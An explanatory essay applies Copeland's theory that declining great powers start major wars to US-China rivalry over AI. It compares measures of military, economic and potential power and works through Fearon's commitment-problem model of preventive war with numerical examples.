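# Military, economic and potential power as measures of decline when AI is the driver

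## Copeland's theory: why declining powers start major wars

The political scientist Dale Copeland set out dynamic differentials theory in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) to explain why great powers, the few states strong enough to shape a whole international system, start their largest wars. The theory holds that a strong state is most likely to start such a war when it expects to get weaker. Copeland built it on historical cases, especially Germany before the two World Wars. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the theory because the United States and China both treat AI as a source of national power, and a state that owes part of its position to a technology can lose that advantage when a rival catches up.

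Copeland wanted one explanation for major wars in every century, so he set aside causes that come and go and looked at relative power, which every government watches. He defines a major war as one of the highest intensity that involves all the great powers of a system and could eliminate one or more of them. In a review of the book, *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* ("Another Realist Reading of the Origins of Major War"), the Chinese scholar Wei Zongyou (2002) counts only ten, from the struggle between Athens and Sparta to the Cold War, which is included even though the superpowers never fought each other directly. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Vietnam War are excluded despite their many deaths, because the first was between two states and the second was regional.

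### The three assertions

The main explanatory variable in Copeland's theory is the dynamic differential, the gap in military power between great powers together with the expected trend of that gap. The trend matters because two states with the same lead today are in very different positions if one expects to keep it and the other expects it to be gone in ten years.

From this Copeland draws his first assertion, that in any system the great power most likely to start a major war is the one that is militarily dominant but declining. It is still strong enough to win, and it has a motive to act before it loses its lead. A weak state may have grievances, but it would probably lose.

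A rising state should wait. Suppose a dominant state would have a 70% chance of winning a war against its rising neighbour this year, but only a 40% chance a decade from now. The neighbour's chance would grow from 30% to 60%, so it does best to avoid war for those ten years, and by then it may get much of what it wants without fighting. But if the dominant state's leaders think a war is coming anyway, or that the neighbour will one day be able to dictate terms, they do better to fight this year than later.

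Copeland adds that a rising state has reason to wait even if it cares more about prestige than safety, because a war at the peak of its power would bring more prestige with smaller losses. In Wei's account of the argument, every major war between rational, security-seeking states must therefore be preventive, meaning that a state starts it now to avoid a worse position later.

The second assertion is that the military strength a declining state needs before it starts a major war depends on the number of great powers. In a multipolar system, which has several, a state that bids for dominance will face the others, singly or in alliance, so it needs a significant military lead over each of them before war looks worth the risk. In a bipolar system, which has two, no third great power can join the other side, so a declining state can attack when it is only roughly equal to its rival, and sometimes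 when it is weaker. Copeland points to Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs, pairs that were essentially equal when they went to war.

If the United States and China are the only great powers in 2026, either could meet the military condition without being clearly stronger than the other. If Russia or any other state is also a great power, the condition is harder to meet.

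Copeland's third assertion is that major war becomes more probable when leaders see their state's decline as both deep and inevitable. Decline is common, and states mostly live with it. Major war risks the state's own survival, so a rational government will try less dangerous remedies as long as it believes they can work, such as a harder diplomatic line, an arms programme, or a crisis that forces the rival to back down. But a crisis can escalate into a war that nobody chose. Leaders therefore have to weigh the risk of letting the balance shift against the risk of setting off a war by trying to stop it. Copeland argues that in each of the key crises of the early Cold War, the state that foresaw its own decline brought on the crisis.

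Copeland distinguishes military, economic and potential power because leaders can't judge from the present military balance alone whether a decline is deep and inevitable. A state can hold a military lead while its economic and potential power decline relative to its rivals, and its leaders can use those trends to judge whether the lead will last.

Germany before 1914 is the theory's model case. According to Wei's summary of Copeland's archival research, German leaders believed they had military superiority from about 1904, but they saw Russia industrialising quickly and concluded that the balance would shift in Russia's favour. In this account, they therefore expanded the army, planned for a war on two fronts, used the press to prepare the public, arranged for the blame to fall on Russia and France, and used the assassination at Sarajevo as the occasion for war.

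Many historians would object to that account. Wei admires the book but warns that readers may not accept fear of Russia as the main cause of either World War. Fritz Fischer, the historian whose work set the terms of the debate, traced Germany's policy to its unstable domestic politics instead. A discussion of 1914 on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, in which Copeland took part, showed that disinterested scholars still cannot agree more than a century later. The *American Political Science Review*'s notice of *The Origins of Major War* (2001), however, found Copeland's diagnosis substantially correct. Because the theory rests on only ten wars, and the best-documented of them is in dispute, it is more useful for understanding what tempts a declining state than for predicting what that state will do.

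### Where Copeland parts from other realists

Realists such as Copeland explain the behaviour of states mainly by power and insecurity in a world with no government above them. Three older realist theories disagree with his, and with one another, about which distribution of power is dangerous.

Classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau hold that war is likely when one state is much stronger than the rest and unlikely when power is balanced, because a superior state will give in to greed or the desire for glory. Copeland also focuses on differences in power, but he objects that this theory is static and so cannot explain why evenly matched states such as Carthage and Rome fought.

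Neorealism emphasizes anarchy, meaning the absence of any central authority, and the number of great powers. Waltz (2000), the school's leading figure, holds that competition among many powers is more complicated than competition between two because states are less sure of one another's capabilities, so two-power systems should be safer. Copeland reaches nearly the opposite view, for the reason given above about third parties. He adds that the number of great powers can stay the same for decades, so it cannot explain why war came in one year rather than another.

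Hegemonic stability theory, which A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin developed, comes closest to the popular view that rising powers start wars. It holds that a single dominant state keeps order, and that war comes when a challenger draws nearly level and attacks to claim the status it feels it has earned. Copeland replies that a state that will be stronger next year has no reason to attack this year. Copeland also cites estimates by Jacek Kugler and William Domke, who work in the same tradition as Organski and Gilpin. They estimated that Germany in 1914 had almost as much military power in the field as Britain, Russia and France combined, and in 1939–40 almost twice as much as France and Britain together. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the theory's claim that the challenger attacks when it has only just caught up.

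### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that states are rational, seek security, and are uncertain about what other states will want in the future. Copeland models it on microeconomics, where economists assume that every firm maximises profit and then work out how its behaviour changes with prices. Here every state maximises security, and its behaviour changes with the size and trend of the gaps in power. Copeland holds ideology, type of government and the character of leaders constant. They may matter in practice, but the aim is to see how much the theory can explain without them. That leaves out a lot in Hitler's case, but Copeland still argues that German leaders of the 1930s, like those of 1914, acted chiefly on fear of Russian growth.

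The assumption about future intentions explains why even a peaceful rising state can frighten its rivals. Its present government may want nothing from other states and say so honestly, but its rivals will have to deal with whoever governs it in twenty years, when it is far more powerful. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about advanced AI, Patell and Guest (2026) call this the "type shift" problem. Officials and their aims change, and great power may itself change them. Patell and Guest also describe a "power shift" problem. A state may keep a promise today because breaking it would do the state serious harm, but the promise may bind it very little once the gains from breaking it become enormous. So even a sincere promise may not reassure a state that expects to fall behind.

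Copeland's later books add trade to the theory. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, his "dynamic realism" holds that leaders who expect to keep access to vital markets and materials tend to cooperate, while those who expect to lose it turn to hard-line policies that often end in war. Japan in 1941, under an American embargo, is the standard example. In this version of the theory, a declining state also fears a rival's ability to cut off its access to markets and materials.

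### Why AI is awkward for the theory

Copeland applied the theory to the United States and China in the closing pages of the 2000 book. China's economy was then growing two or three times as fast as any other great power's, and at that rate its output would match America's within a few decades. But the United States was far ahead in all three types of power, so Copeland advised it to keep engaging with China. He expected the hard choice to come ten or twenty years later. According to Wei's account of the passage, that choice would depend less on Chinese goodwill than on how deep and inevitable Americans thought their decline was, and on how risky a hard line looked.

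Those years have passed, and AI is now part of the judgement. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, calls technology the central front in the competition between the two countries and lists semiconductors and AI among its leading sectors.

Chips here are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. Taiwan, whose status China and the United States dispute, makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips. Compute is the processing capacity that chips provide, and AI developers use it to train and run models. Training a model means feeding it data and adjusting its parameters, the long list of numbers (also called weights) that determine how it responds, until its answers are good. This takes a lot of compute and happens before release. Running the model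 means using the trained parameters to answer a question or do a task, which takes compute every time.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access. Others release models with open weights, which anyone, including a rival government, can download and run on their own chips without the developer's permission.

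AI is hard to place in Copeland's categories of military, economic and potential power. The same chips can help a military staff choose targets, answer a bank's customers or train the next model. In its AI action plan of July 2025, the US government expects whichever country dominates the technology to gain economic, military and geopolitical advantages all at once. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) calls that premise misleading because the United States and China are not on the same path to leadership. An opinion column in the Miami Herald questions whether America's edge in frontier models is a definite advantage in hard power while China pulls ahead in machine tools, robots, ships and drones. These writers mostly agree about what each country has, but they disagree about what kind of power an AI lead is.

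Relative power is also harder to measure because private companies build the leading American models. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' views of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which found that the analysts consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. If Beijing measures power this way, it can see an American company's new model as a shift in the balance between states even when the Pentagon has no use for the model.

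AI capabilities are also hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Copeland when they ask whether an AI race could cause a preventive war. They observe that AI "escapes easy counting" in a way that planes and missiles do not, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win, or each conclude that it was the one declining.

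That last possibility is real, because AI could make either country the declining power. American leaders might see their lead shrinking. Chinese leaders might fear that the United States is about to build systems that outperform people at most mental work and so gain permanent dominance, a fear Patell and Guest want to allay. Analysts disagree widely about how likely such fears are to lead to an attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines the variables that would drive the risk, and Patell and Guest place Zachary Burdette's work at the sceptical end of the debate. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. They note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as science fiction, and that an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. They add that both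 countries have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a worse position.

What Copeland's theory predicts about losing an AI lead depends on which kind of power the lead is. If it is military power, a United States that loses it has more to fear but less to attack with, and may become too weak to start a major war. If it is economic or potential power, American forces could remain the strongest in the world for years while the country gradually lost the means to keep them that way. Copeland places Germany in this position in 1914.

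## Military, economic and potential power: what each one measures

Copeland's three kinds of power differ mainly in how soon a state can fight with them. Military power is the forces and weapons a state can use now or after a brief mobilisation, including trained reservists and stocks of shells as well as units on duty. Economic power is a state's total economic activity. Copeland's example of a measure, in Wei's summary, is gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's people and companies produce in a year. The more familiar gross domestic product (GDP) instead counts production inside the country's borders, but the two are close for large economies. Potential power is all the human and physical resources that a state could eventually turn into measurable output but has not yet, including population, reserves of raw materials, technological level, education and undeveloped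 land.

An iron deposit that nobody has mined is potential power. The ore adds to economic power in the year a company mines and sells it. It becomes military power only after a shipyard has built a destroyer from steel made with the ore and a navy has trained a crew to sail it.

With enough urgency, a state can turn potential and economic power into military power very fast. John Mearsheimer's *Wealth and Power* (2001), a chapter of a book on great-power politics, puts American spending against the Axis powers between 1941 and 1945 at about $306 billion, roughly three times the country's 1940 GNP. That averages about three-fifths of 1940 GNP per year for five years. The United States managed this partly by switching car plants to tanks and aircraft, which turned economic power into military power. It also used unemployed workers and idle machines, which had been potential power in 1940.

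### Three tests for an asset

These definitions imply three tests that anyone can apply to a particular asset.

Military power measures what a state can use in a war now. That includes a missile in its silo, and also a civilian car ferry if the army has already practised loading armoured vehicles onto it, as China's has. A car factory doesn't count, because it would need months of retooling before it made anything a soldier could use.

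Whether an asset counts as economic or potential power depends on whether this year's output already includes what it yields. GDP measures a flow, the goods and services produced in one year, while a factory or a trained workforce is a stock that produces the flow. A factory at full capacity therefore already counts toward economic power through its products. If it runs at half capacity, the idle half is potential power. Similarly, a welder's skills count toward economic power when the welder has a job and are potential power otherwise.

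Potential resources differ in how long they would take to convert into usable power and what else the conversion would need. A ferry takes days, a student needs several years to become an engineer, and a newborn needs about two decades to become a soldier. An empty region may need even longer to fill with roads and towns. Conversion time matters a lot for Copeland's theory, because leaders who fear the next ten years should count their rival's students but can mostly leave out its newborns.

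An asset can count toward more than one measure of power. A ferry that can carry tanks adds to economic output through its fares and also counts as a landing craft. But it can't do both jobs at once, and a state that turns economic power into military power usually gives up some output.

### Technology and population point both ways

Copeland includes "technological level" in potential power, but much of a country's technology already contributes to its economic output. A modern steel mill makes more steel per worker than an old one, and GNP includes the extra steel. An analyst who adds up the sales of China's electric-car makers and then credits China separately for its advanced battery technology is counting some of the same technology twice.

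The test about output removes most of the double counting. Knowledge that companies have already built into machines and products counts as economic power, and knowledge built into working weapons counts as military power. Potential power then covers only the knowledge not yet in use: methods that engineers understand but firms have not adopted, research that has not yet led to a product, and the skill to come up with the next method.

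A low level of technology can also be an opportunity, because a poor country can buy, copy or learn what others have invented, while a country at the frontier has to invent in order to grow. According to Wei, Copeland in 2000 counted China's backwardness in science and technology against its potential power. But that backwardness also left China with a great deal to adopt, and adopting it produced much of the growth of the next two decades. A state's potential power may therefore depend less on its level of technology on a given date than on whether it has the schools, capital and access to foreign knowledge to raise that level.

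Population poses a similar problem. It is listed as a resource, but Copeland cited China's excessively large population as one reason for the country's *inferiority* in potential power. The two positions are compatible if people are an asset only to the extent that a state can educate, equip and employ them, and a burden until then. The definition doesn't set the point at which people become an asset, and for a country of 1.4 billion, where that point is set changes the assessment of its potential power.

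### How potential power differs from Mearsheimer's latent power

Other scholars use terms similar to Copeland's with slightly different meanings. Mearsheimer, who holds that force ultimately decides international politics, distinguishes military power from latent power. Military power rests mainly on a state's army and the air and naval forces that support it. Latent power consists of the social and economic resources a state uses to build those forces, chiefly wealth and population.

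He then measures latent power by wealth alone, reasoning that a very rich state must have many people but a populous state need not be rich. During the Cold War, China and India each had more people than either superpower, but neither was a great power.

Mearsheimer's latent power roughly combines Copeland's economic and potential power, but Mearsheimer's measure counts only what a state already produces. A country with huge idle resources and modest output will therefore score low. Tsarist Russia is the extreme case. Mearsheimer finds that it had little latent power, while the German leaders in Copeland's account feared its potential above everything else. Both can be right, because Mearsheimer assesses the forces Russia could have fielded at the time, while the German leaders were thinking about those it could field in 1920.

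Mearsheimer also uses GNP with caution, because he wants to measure "mobilizable wealth", the part of output that a government can divert to its forces, together with the industries that make the most advanced weapons. Between 1815 and 1914 Britain and Russia had similar GNPs, but Russia's came largely from peasants who ate much of what they grew, so the state could not spend that output on its forces. He therefore uses an index that gives equal weight to iron and steel production and to energy consumption for the years 1816 to 1960, and GNP only after that.

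At the turn of the century he thought that GNP still made China look stronger than it was, because about 18% of Chinese wealth was in agriculture, against 2% in the United States and Japan. He expected the distortion to fade as China modernised, and most of it has, with agriculture making up only 6.7% of Chinese GDP in 2025.

### The United States and China, 2000 and 2026

Wei gives Copeland's reasons for placing the United States ahead of China in all three kinds of power in 2000. In economic power, China was still a developing country, with a weak industrial base and 80% of its people in farming. That share must refer to the rural population as a whole, since Chinese statistics for 2000 put about half the workforce in agriculture. In potential power, China had vast territory but too many people and too little science. In military power, it was far behind the United States.

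A quarter of a century later the picture is mixed.

| Measure | United States | China | Larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2026 | $32.6 trillion | $21.6 trillion | United States, 1.5 times |
| GDP at purchasing-power parity, 2026 | $32.6 trillion | $44.6 trillion | China, 1.4 times |
| GDP per head at market exchange rates, 2026 | about $95,000 | about $15,400 | United States, 6.2 times |
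| GDP per head at purchasing-power parity, 2026 | about $95,000 | about $31,800 | United States, 3 times |
| Share of world manufacturing output, mid-2020s | about 17% | about 28% | China, 1.6 times |
| Military spending, 2024 | $997 billion | $314 billion | United States, 3.2 times |
| Population | about 343 million | about 1.4 billion | China, 4.1 times |

The two GDP figures for China measure the same output. The market figure converts yuan into dollars at the market exchange rate. The purchasing-power figure adjusts for the lower cost of things like haircuts, flats and welders' labour in China, and so values Chinese output at closer to American prices.

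Copeland allowed a few decades for China's output to catch up with America's. Measured by purchasing power, it took about fourteen years, since Statistics Times (2025) dates the overtaking to 2014. At market rates, China's output has not caught up.

The better measure of economic power depends on what the state needs to buy. The figure at market exchange rates is better for oil, foreign machinery and the support of third countries, which a state has to buy with dollars or something exchangeable for dollars. The purchasing-power figure is more useful for judging a long war fought from home production, because a government pays domestic prices for its own soldiers and for ships built in its own yards from its own steel. But the purchasing-power figure accounts poorly for differences in the quality of goods, which matter a lot in weapons.

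GDP at market exchange rates also changes when currencies move, even if output stays the same. If the yuan rose 5% against the dollar, China's GDP in dollars would grow by more than a trillion dollars with no increase in production. Forecasters have to assume away such movements. The International Monetary Fund's twice-yearly *World Economic Outlook* (2026) holds most real exchange rates at their average from the last day of July through the end of August. It also includes a second version of its overview of the world economy, with countries weighted at market exchange rates.

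Manufacturing is the part of economic power most closely tied to weapons production, and China leads in it by a wide margin even at market prices. Mearsheimer's old index, based on steel and energy, would put China further ahead, because China makes about twelve times as much steel as the United States and consumes far more energy. But that index suits a war of tanks and battleships, and Mearsheimer did not use it for the years after 1960.

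The United States still spends about three times as much as China on its military. In *Methods of National Power Analysis* (2026), Nicholas Kitchen, an international relations scholar at the University of Surrey, gives two reasons to treat such comparisons with care. First, spending measures what a state puts in, not the capability it gets out, so cost overruns, corruption and veterans' pensions all raise the figure without adding any capability. Second, one year's budget leaves out everything the state bought in earlier years. Counting those earlier purchases favours the United States, which has been buying on a large scale for eighty years and has more military aircraft than the next five countries combined.

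Lower prices in China also narrow the American lead in military spending. At market exchange rates, the United States spends 3.2 times as much as China. If China's military budget stretched about twice as far as the exchange rate implies, as money does in its economy as a whole, it would be worth some $650 billion and the ratio would fall to about 1.5. This adjustment is too large, because conscripts and concrete are cheap in China but jet engines and satellites are not half price. The true ratio probably lies between the two.

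The parts of each force are also hard to add together. China has more warships, but American ships are larger on average and include far more aircraft carriers. Mearsheimer treats armies as the core of military power because only they can take and hold territory, but an ocean separates the United States and China, and a war between them would begin with ships, aircraft and missiles. Kitchen doubts that land, sea, air, space and cyber forces can be combined into a single figure unless the analyst first specifies the type of war.

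Potential power is the hardest of the three to measure, but output per head gives a rough idea of how much China has yet to convert into economic power. At purchasing-power parity, the average Chinese person produces about a third as much as the average American. If that share rose to a half, with both populations and American output unchanged, the Chinese economy would be worth about $67 trillion, twice the size of America's. Part of this unused potential is in agriculture, which employs 22% of Chinese workers but produces less than 7% of output. A farm worker therefore produces only about a quarter as much as a worker elsewhere in the economy, so moving workers from farms to factories or offices converts some potential power into economic power.

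That arithmetic shows room to grow, but it doesn't guarantee growth. China's population has been falling since 2022. It was about 4.4 times America's in 2000, by Mearsheimer's figures, and the ratio has since dropped to 4.1. Many countries have also stopped catching up long before they reached half of American income. Still, Copeland could treat China's large population as a burden in 2000, whereas today China also has near-universal schooling and the world's largest industrial base.

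So his verdict of 2000 still holds for military power, though by a smaller margin, and for economic power only at market exchange rates. Whether it holds for potential power is now a matter of judgement, because China has more people and more unconverted capacity, the United States has higher output per person and a growing population, and which country leads in technology depends on the field.

### Measures that combine everything

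Scholars have built several indices that reduce a state's power to a single number so that states can be ranked. The best known is the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on conflict. A state's score is the unweighted average of its shares of the world total in six categories: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

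China now leads the United States on five of the index's six measures, all but military spending, and its overall score has been higher since the 1990s. The index therefore already ranked China first when Copeland judged it to be behind in every kind of power. Most people who remember the year 2000 would agree with Copeland. The index measures quantity without adjusting for quality, so a hundred farmers add more to the score than ten engineers, and a tonne of cheap construction steel adds as much as a tonne of the alloy in a submarine's hull.

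The American political scientist Michael Beckley objected to exactly this and in 2018 proposed a measure of *net* resources. A large population produces a lot, but the state also has to feed, police and care for it, and only what is left over is available for use against rivals. Imperial China in the nineteenth century had one of the largest economies in the world and lost wars to Britain and then Japan. Beckley's remedy is to multiply GDP, which stands for size, by GDP per head, which stands for efficiency:

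net power = GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

In the 2026 figures at market exchange rates, American GDP is 1.51 times China's and American GDP per head is 6.2 times China's. Multiplying the two ratios gives the United States a score a little over nine times China's. At purchasing-power parity, America's GDP is only 0.73 times China's, but its GDP per head is 3 times as high, so its score is about 2.2 times China's. The United States comes first either way, but the choice of prices alone determines whether its lead is ninefold or twofold, and the two call for very different policies.

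The second form of the equation also gives the output at which China would match the United States. Because China has 4.1 times as many people, its output would have to be about twice America's (the square root of 4.1). At purchasing-power parity, it is 1.4 times America's. China would reach the required level when its output per person was about half of America's.

Population appears in that equation only as a divisor, so if China lost 100 million people and its output stayed the same, its score would rise by nearly 8%. That may be reasonable for measuring what a government can spend today. As a guide to the next thirty years, it conflicts with Copeland's idea of potential power, in which people who do not yet produce much give a rival reason to worry. Beckley's equation is best read as a refined measure of economic power, closer than plain GDP to what a state could divert to its forces.

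There is also no strong reason to give size and efficiency equal weight. If the formula used the fourth root of GDP per head instead of GDP per head itself, China would come out slightly ahead at purchasing-power parity.

Kitchen argues that measures combining different kinds of power share a general fault, because there is no common unit for comparing a fleet with a steel industry or a currency. Anyone who combines them has to choose which resources to include and how to weight them, and then tends to judge the result by whether it looks right. This problem would matter less if states could easily convert one resource into another, but Kitchen holds that most resources convert poorly.

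The underlying data can also be unreliable. Kitchen's example is Nigeria, which revised its GDP statistics in 2014 and raised the total by 89%. Nobody concluded that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, but Beckley's formula, which squares GDP, would have multiplied its score by about 3.6.

Kitchen accepts numerical measures but thinks they work best within one field, especially economics, finance and technology, where money offers a natural unit. Even there, the analyst has to ask how advantage arises. It may depend on rank, on the size of the gap, or on control of a chokepoint that output figures would not reveal, such as America's position in the dollar payment system. He warns most sharply about dashboards, the displays of weighted indicators that governments like to commission. Officials start by using an indicator as a stand-in for power and end up trying to improve the indicator,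 much as the owner of a fitness tracker may stop thinking about health and count steps. The same warning would apply to compute, which some AI researchers have proposed as an indicator of national power.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Copeland's scheme, because it never adds the three kinds of power together. Kitchen also grants that aggregate measures can serve as a baseline for scholars explaining major wars, as Copeland was, and objects mainly to their use in making policy. But the criticism that resources convert poorly into military power does apply to Copeland's theory. In that theory, a declining state fears its rival's factories and schools because it expects the rival to turn them into military power. If resources convert as badly as Kitchen thinks, some of that fear is misplaced. Mearsheimer points out that Japan, for example, has been rich for decades without becoming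 a great military power.

Misplaced fear can still start a war, and the trend leaders expect can depend on which measure they watch. At market exchange rates, China's GDP rose from 41% of America's in 2010 to 71% in 2020, then fell to 64% in 2025, largely because American prices rose faster than Chinese ones and the yuan weakened. An official in Washington watching that series could reasonably have concluded that the decline was over. At purchasing-power parity, however, China's output passed $20 trillion one year before America's did and $30 trillion three years before. It passed $40 trillion in 2025, a mark the United States is forecast to reach in 2031.

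## What makes a decline deep and what makes it inevitable

Copeland looks at what causes declines to pick out the ones that might lead to war. Two states could lose the same amount of military power in a decade, one because its economy has stopped growing and the other because its rival has signed a useful treaty. The state with the stalled economy has far more reason to despair.

### Three forms of decline

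In Wei's summary, Copeland describes three forms of decline. One is entrenched relative stagnation, in which a state's economy, technology and social foundations steadily worsen compared with those of other states.

In another case, a state is militarily strong but has less economic and potential power than its rival. The state may be growing at a healthy rate, but it still falls behind because the rival has more people, land and raw materials and has only begun to use them.

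The last form is the power oscillation, in which a state loses some of its military and diplomatic position because a rival has short-run success in an arms race or in making alliances. The economy and population that support the state's forces remain as large as before.

Copeland treats decline caused by stagnation and an inferior power base as deep and inevitable. A stagnating state whose economy grows by 1% a year while its rival's grows by 4% halves in size relative to that rival in about 24 years. Its government can reform the schools or the tax system, but reforms take years to work and compete with the army for money. Buying more weapons helps for a while, but it takes engineers and capital from industries that are already falling behind.

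An inferior power base is a problem even for a well-run state, because its military lead lasts only as long as its richer rival chooses not to match its spending. Suppose a dominant state produces 100 a year and spends 8 on its forces, while its rival produces 150 and spends 4.5, or 3%. The dominant state outspends its rival by nearly two to one, but the rival could match it by raising military spending to 5.3% of output. If the dominant state then raised its own spending to 12% of output, the rival would need only 8% to match it.

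A power oscillation is different because the state still has the means to respond. When Germany began building a large battle fleet around 1900, Britain would have lost its naval lead if it had done nothing. But Britain had the shipyards and the tax revenue to build more ships than Germany, and it was still clearly ahead when war began in 1914.

According to Wei, Copeland expects a great power that faces stagnation or an inferior base to turn to preventive war if it is strong enough to fight, whether the system has two great powers or several. A state that faces an oscillation will usually take a hard line or provoke a crisis, and will seldom choose war.

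These categories are useful, but it is easy to put a country in the wrong one, because entrenched stagnation and a single bad decade can look the same while they are happening. In 1995 Japan's GDP at market exchange rates was more than 70% of America's, and many Americans had spent a decade worrying that their country was in lasting industrial decline. Japan's GDP is now less than 15% of America's.

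The Soviet Union in the 1980s is a harder case for the theory. It had a huge army, a stagnating economy and one main rival, yet it gave up its empire in eastern Europe without a major war. Mikhail Gorbachev may not have seen the decline as inevitable, because he believed reform and better relations with the West could still stop it. Nuclear weapons may also explain why there was no major war.

### Germany and Russia before 1914

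Germany before the First World War is Copeland's main example of a strong army on an inferior base, but the figures only partly fit that description.

| 1913 | Germany | Russian Empire |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 67 million | about 170 million |
| Steel production | 17 to 18 million tonnes | under 5 million tonnes |
| Share of world manufacturing output | about 15% | about 8% |

Germany and Russia had roughly equal total output, but the average German produced about two and a half times as much as the average Russian. Germany's lead in steel also grew, from about three times Russia's production in 1900 to more than three and a half times in 1913. A German official who looked only at economic power could have felt fairly safe.

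German leaders had more reason to worry about Russia's potential power. If Russians had made half as much steel per head as Germans did, Russia would have produced about 22 million tonnes, more than Germany. Russia's population had grown by over 30 million since 1900, roughly three times Germany's increase. The gap was both deep and inevitable in the sense that Germany could build more barracks and railways, but no peacetime policy would give it another hundred million people.

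It was less clear how soon Russia could turn those people into power. Its peasants still ate much of what they grew, and, as VoxEU's *The role of economic factors* notes, the governments of less developed countries found it hard to mobilise the rest. Russia was out of the war by early 1918. The war interrupted Russian growth, so we can't tell from its defeat what another twenty years of peace would have done. But the Soviet Union only matched Germany's 1913 steel output in the late 1930s, under Stalin's forced industrialisation.

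German generals were thinking about a much shorter period. In 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917. That spring Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring on a preventive war soon, because Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years. (This is Jagow's own later account.)

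An army programme alone would count as an oscillation in Copeland's scheme, and Germany had just enlarged its own army in 1913. Russia's programme was more frightening because Russia had many more men to call on and could follow it with another programme. German leaders therefore faced a slow change in the power base and a fast one in the armies, and it is hard to say which of the two led them to act in July 1914.

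### Depth and speed, inevitability and likelihood

The depth of a decline, meaning how far the state will have fallen by the end, is easy to confuse with its speed. Henripin (2007), in *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, a thesis on shifts of power between great states, restates Copeland's condition as decline that leaders expect to be "steep and inevitable", but steepness describes speed. A state that goes from twice its rival's strength to half of it over forty years declines deeply but slowly. If it instead went from twice to 1.8 times its rival's strength in a single year, the decline would be fast but would leave it secure.

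Whether a decline is deep depends on what the rival could do with its advantage, not on a fixed percentage. An island with a good navy could fall a long way behind a neighbour's army before it was in danger, but a much smaller loss might endanger a state with an open land border.

Inevitability differs from likelihood in a similar way. A decline is likely if it will probably happen under present policies, and inevitable, in the sense used here, if leaders believe that no policy short of war would stop it. Britain was almost certain to lose its naval lead if it built no ships, but the loss was never inevitable, because Parliament could pay for them. Conversely, a state might give its rival only a one-in-three chance of industrialising successfully, and also believe that it could do nothing to change those odds.

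Depth and inevitability are both beliefs about the future, so leaders can be wrong about them and still act on them. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy, 1987) traces the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their military power and potential are declining relative to a rising adversary, and to their fear of the consequences. Levy distinguishes this from preemption, which is striking first because an enemy attack seems close. A preemptive attacker is worried about the coming days or weeks, while a preventive attacker may expect years of peace on terms it dislikes.

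### Why a declining state might fight: Fearon and Powell's model

Copeland states these conditions in words. The standard mathematical model of preventive war, developed by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, rests on somewhat different assumptions from his, but it shows how the depth, speed and likelihood of a decline can each affect the decision to fight.

War destroys lives and property, so some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute would usually leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that when power is shifting, rational states sometimes fail to agree on such a division because of a commitment problem. The rising state would like to promise generous terms forever, to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. But both sides know it will be able to demand more once it is strong, and there is no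 world government to hold it to its promise.

Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a disputed province. Both value next year's revenue at 0.9 of this year's, the year after that at 0.81, and so on, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. The whole stream is therefore worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the states fight, the winner takes the province for good, and the war costs the declining state a one-off amount *c*.

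The declining state has a 0.6 probability of winning a war this year and a 0.4 probability from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − *c*, or 6 − *c*.

If the declining state waits, it can get at most the whole of this year's revenue, which is 1. From next year the stronger rival will offer only enough to make fighting not worthwhile, so the declining state will get what a war would then be worth to it, 0.4 × 10 − *c*. It will never get less than zero, because it can always give up the province without a fight.

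If war costs 2, fighting now is worth 4. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the declining state attacks even though its rival has offered everything it can this year. If war costs 4, fighting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1, because a war next year would gain the state nothing. At a cost of 5 the two choices are equal, so the state prefers war at any cost below 5, which is half the value of the province.

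If the state's chance will fall only to 0.55, fighting now is still worth 6 − *c*, but waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5.5 − *c*), or 5.95 − 0.9*c*. War then pays only at a cost below 0.5, so making the fall a quarter as large cuts the threshold to a tenth of its earlier value.

Where *q*₁ is the state's chance of winning now, *q*₂ its chance after the decline and *δ* the discount factor, the general condition for war is:

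*c* < [*q*₁ − *δq*₂ − (1 − *δ*)] ÷ (1 − *δ*)²

This is Fearon's condition rewritten from the declining state's point of view. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen 2021) uses an equivalent one. The formula correctly gives a threshold of 0.5 for the smaller fall, but it gives 14 for the larger fall, which is more than the province is worth. That figure is too high because the formula allows the state's later payoff to drop below zero. If the payoff can't go below zero, the threshold is 5.

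The same method gives the thresholds for other kinds of decline:

| What the declining state expects, starting from a 0.6 chance of winning | War pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| A certain fall to 0.4 next year | 5 |
| A certain fall to 0.55 next year | 0.5 |
| A 25% chance of a fall to 0.4 next year, otherwise no change | 0.5 |
| A 50% chance of a fall to 0.4 next year, otherwise no change | about 4.2 |
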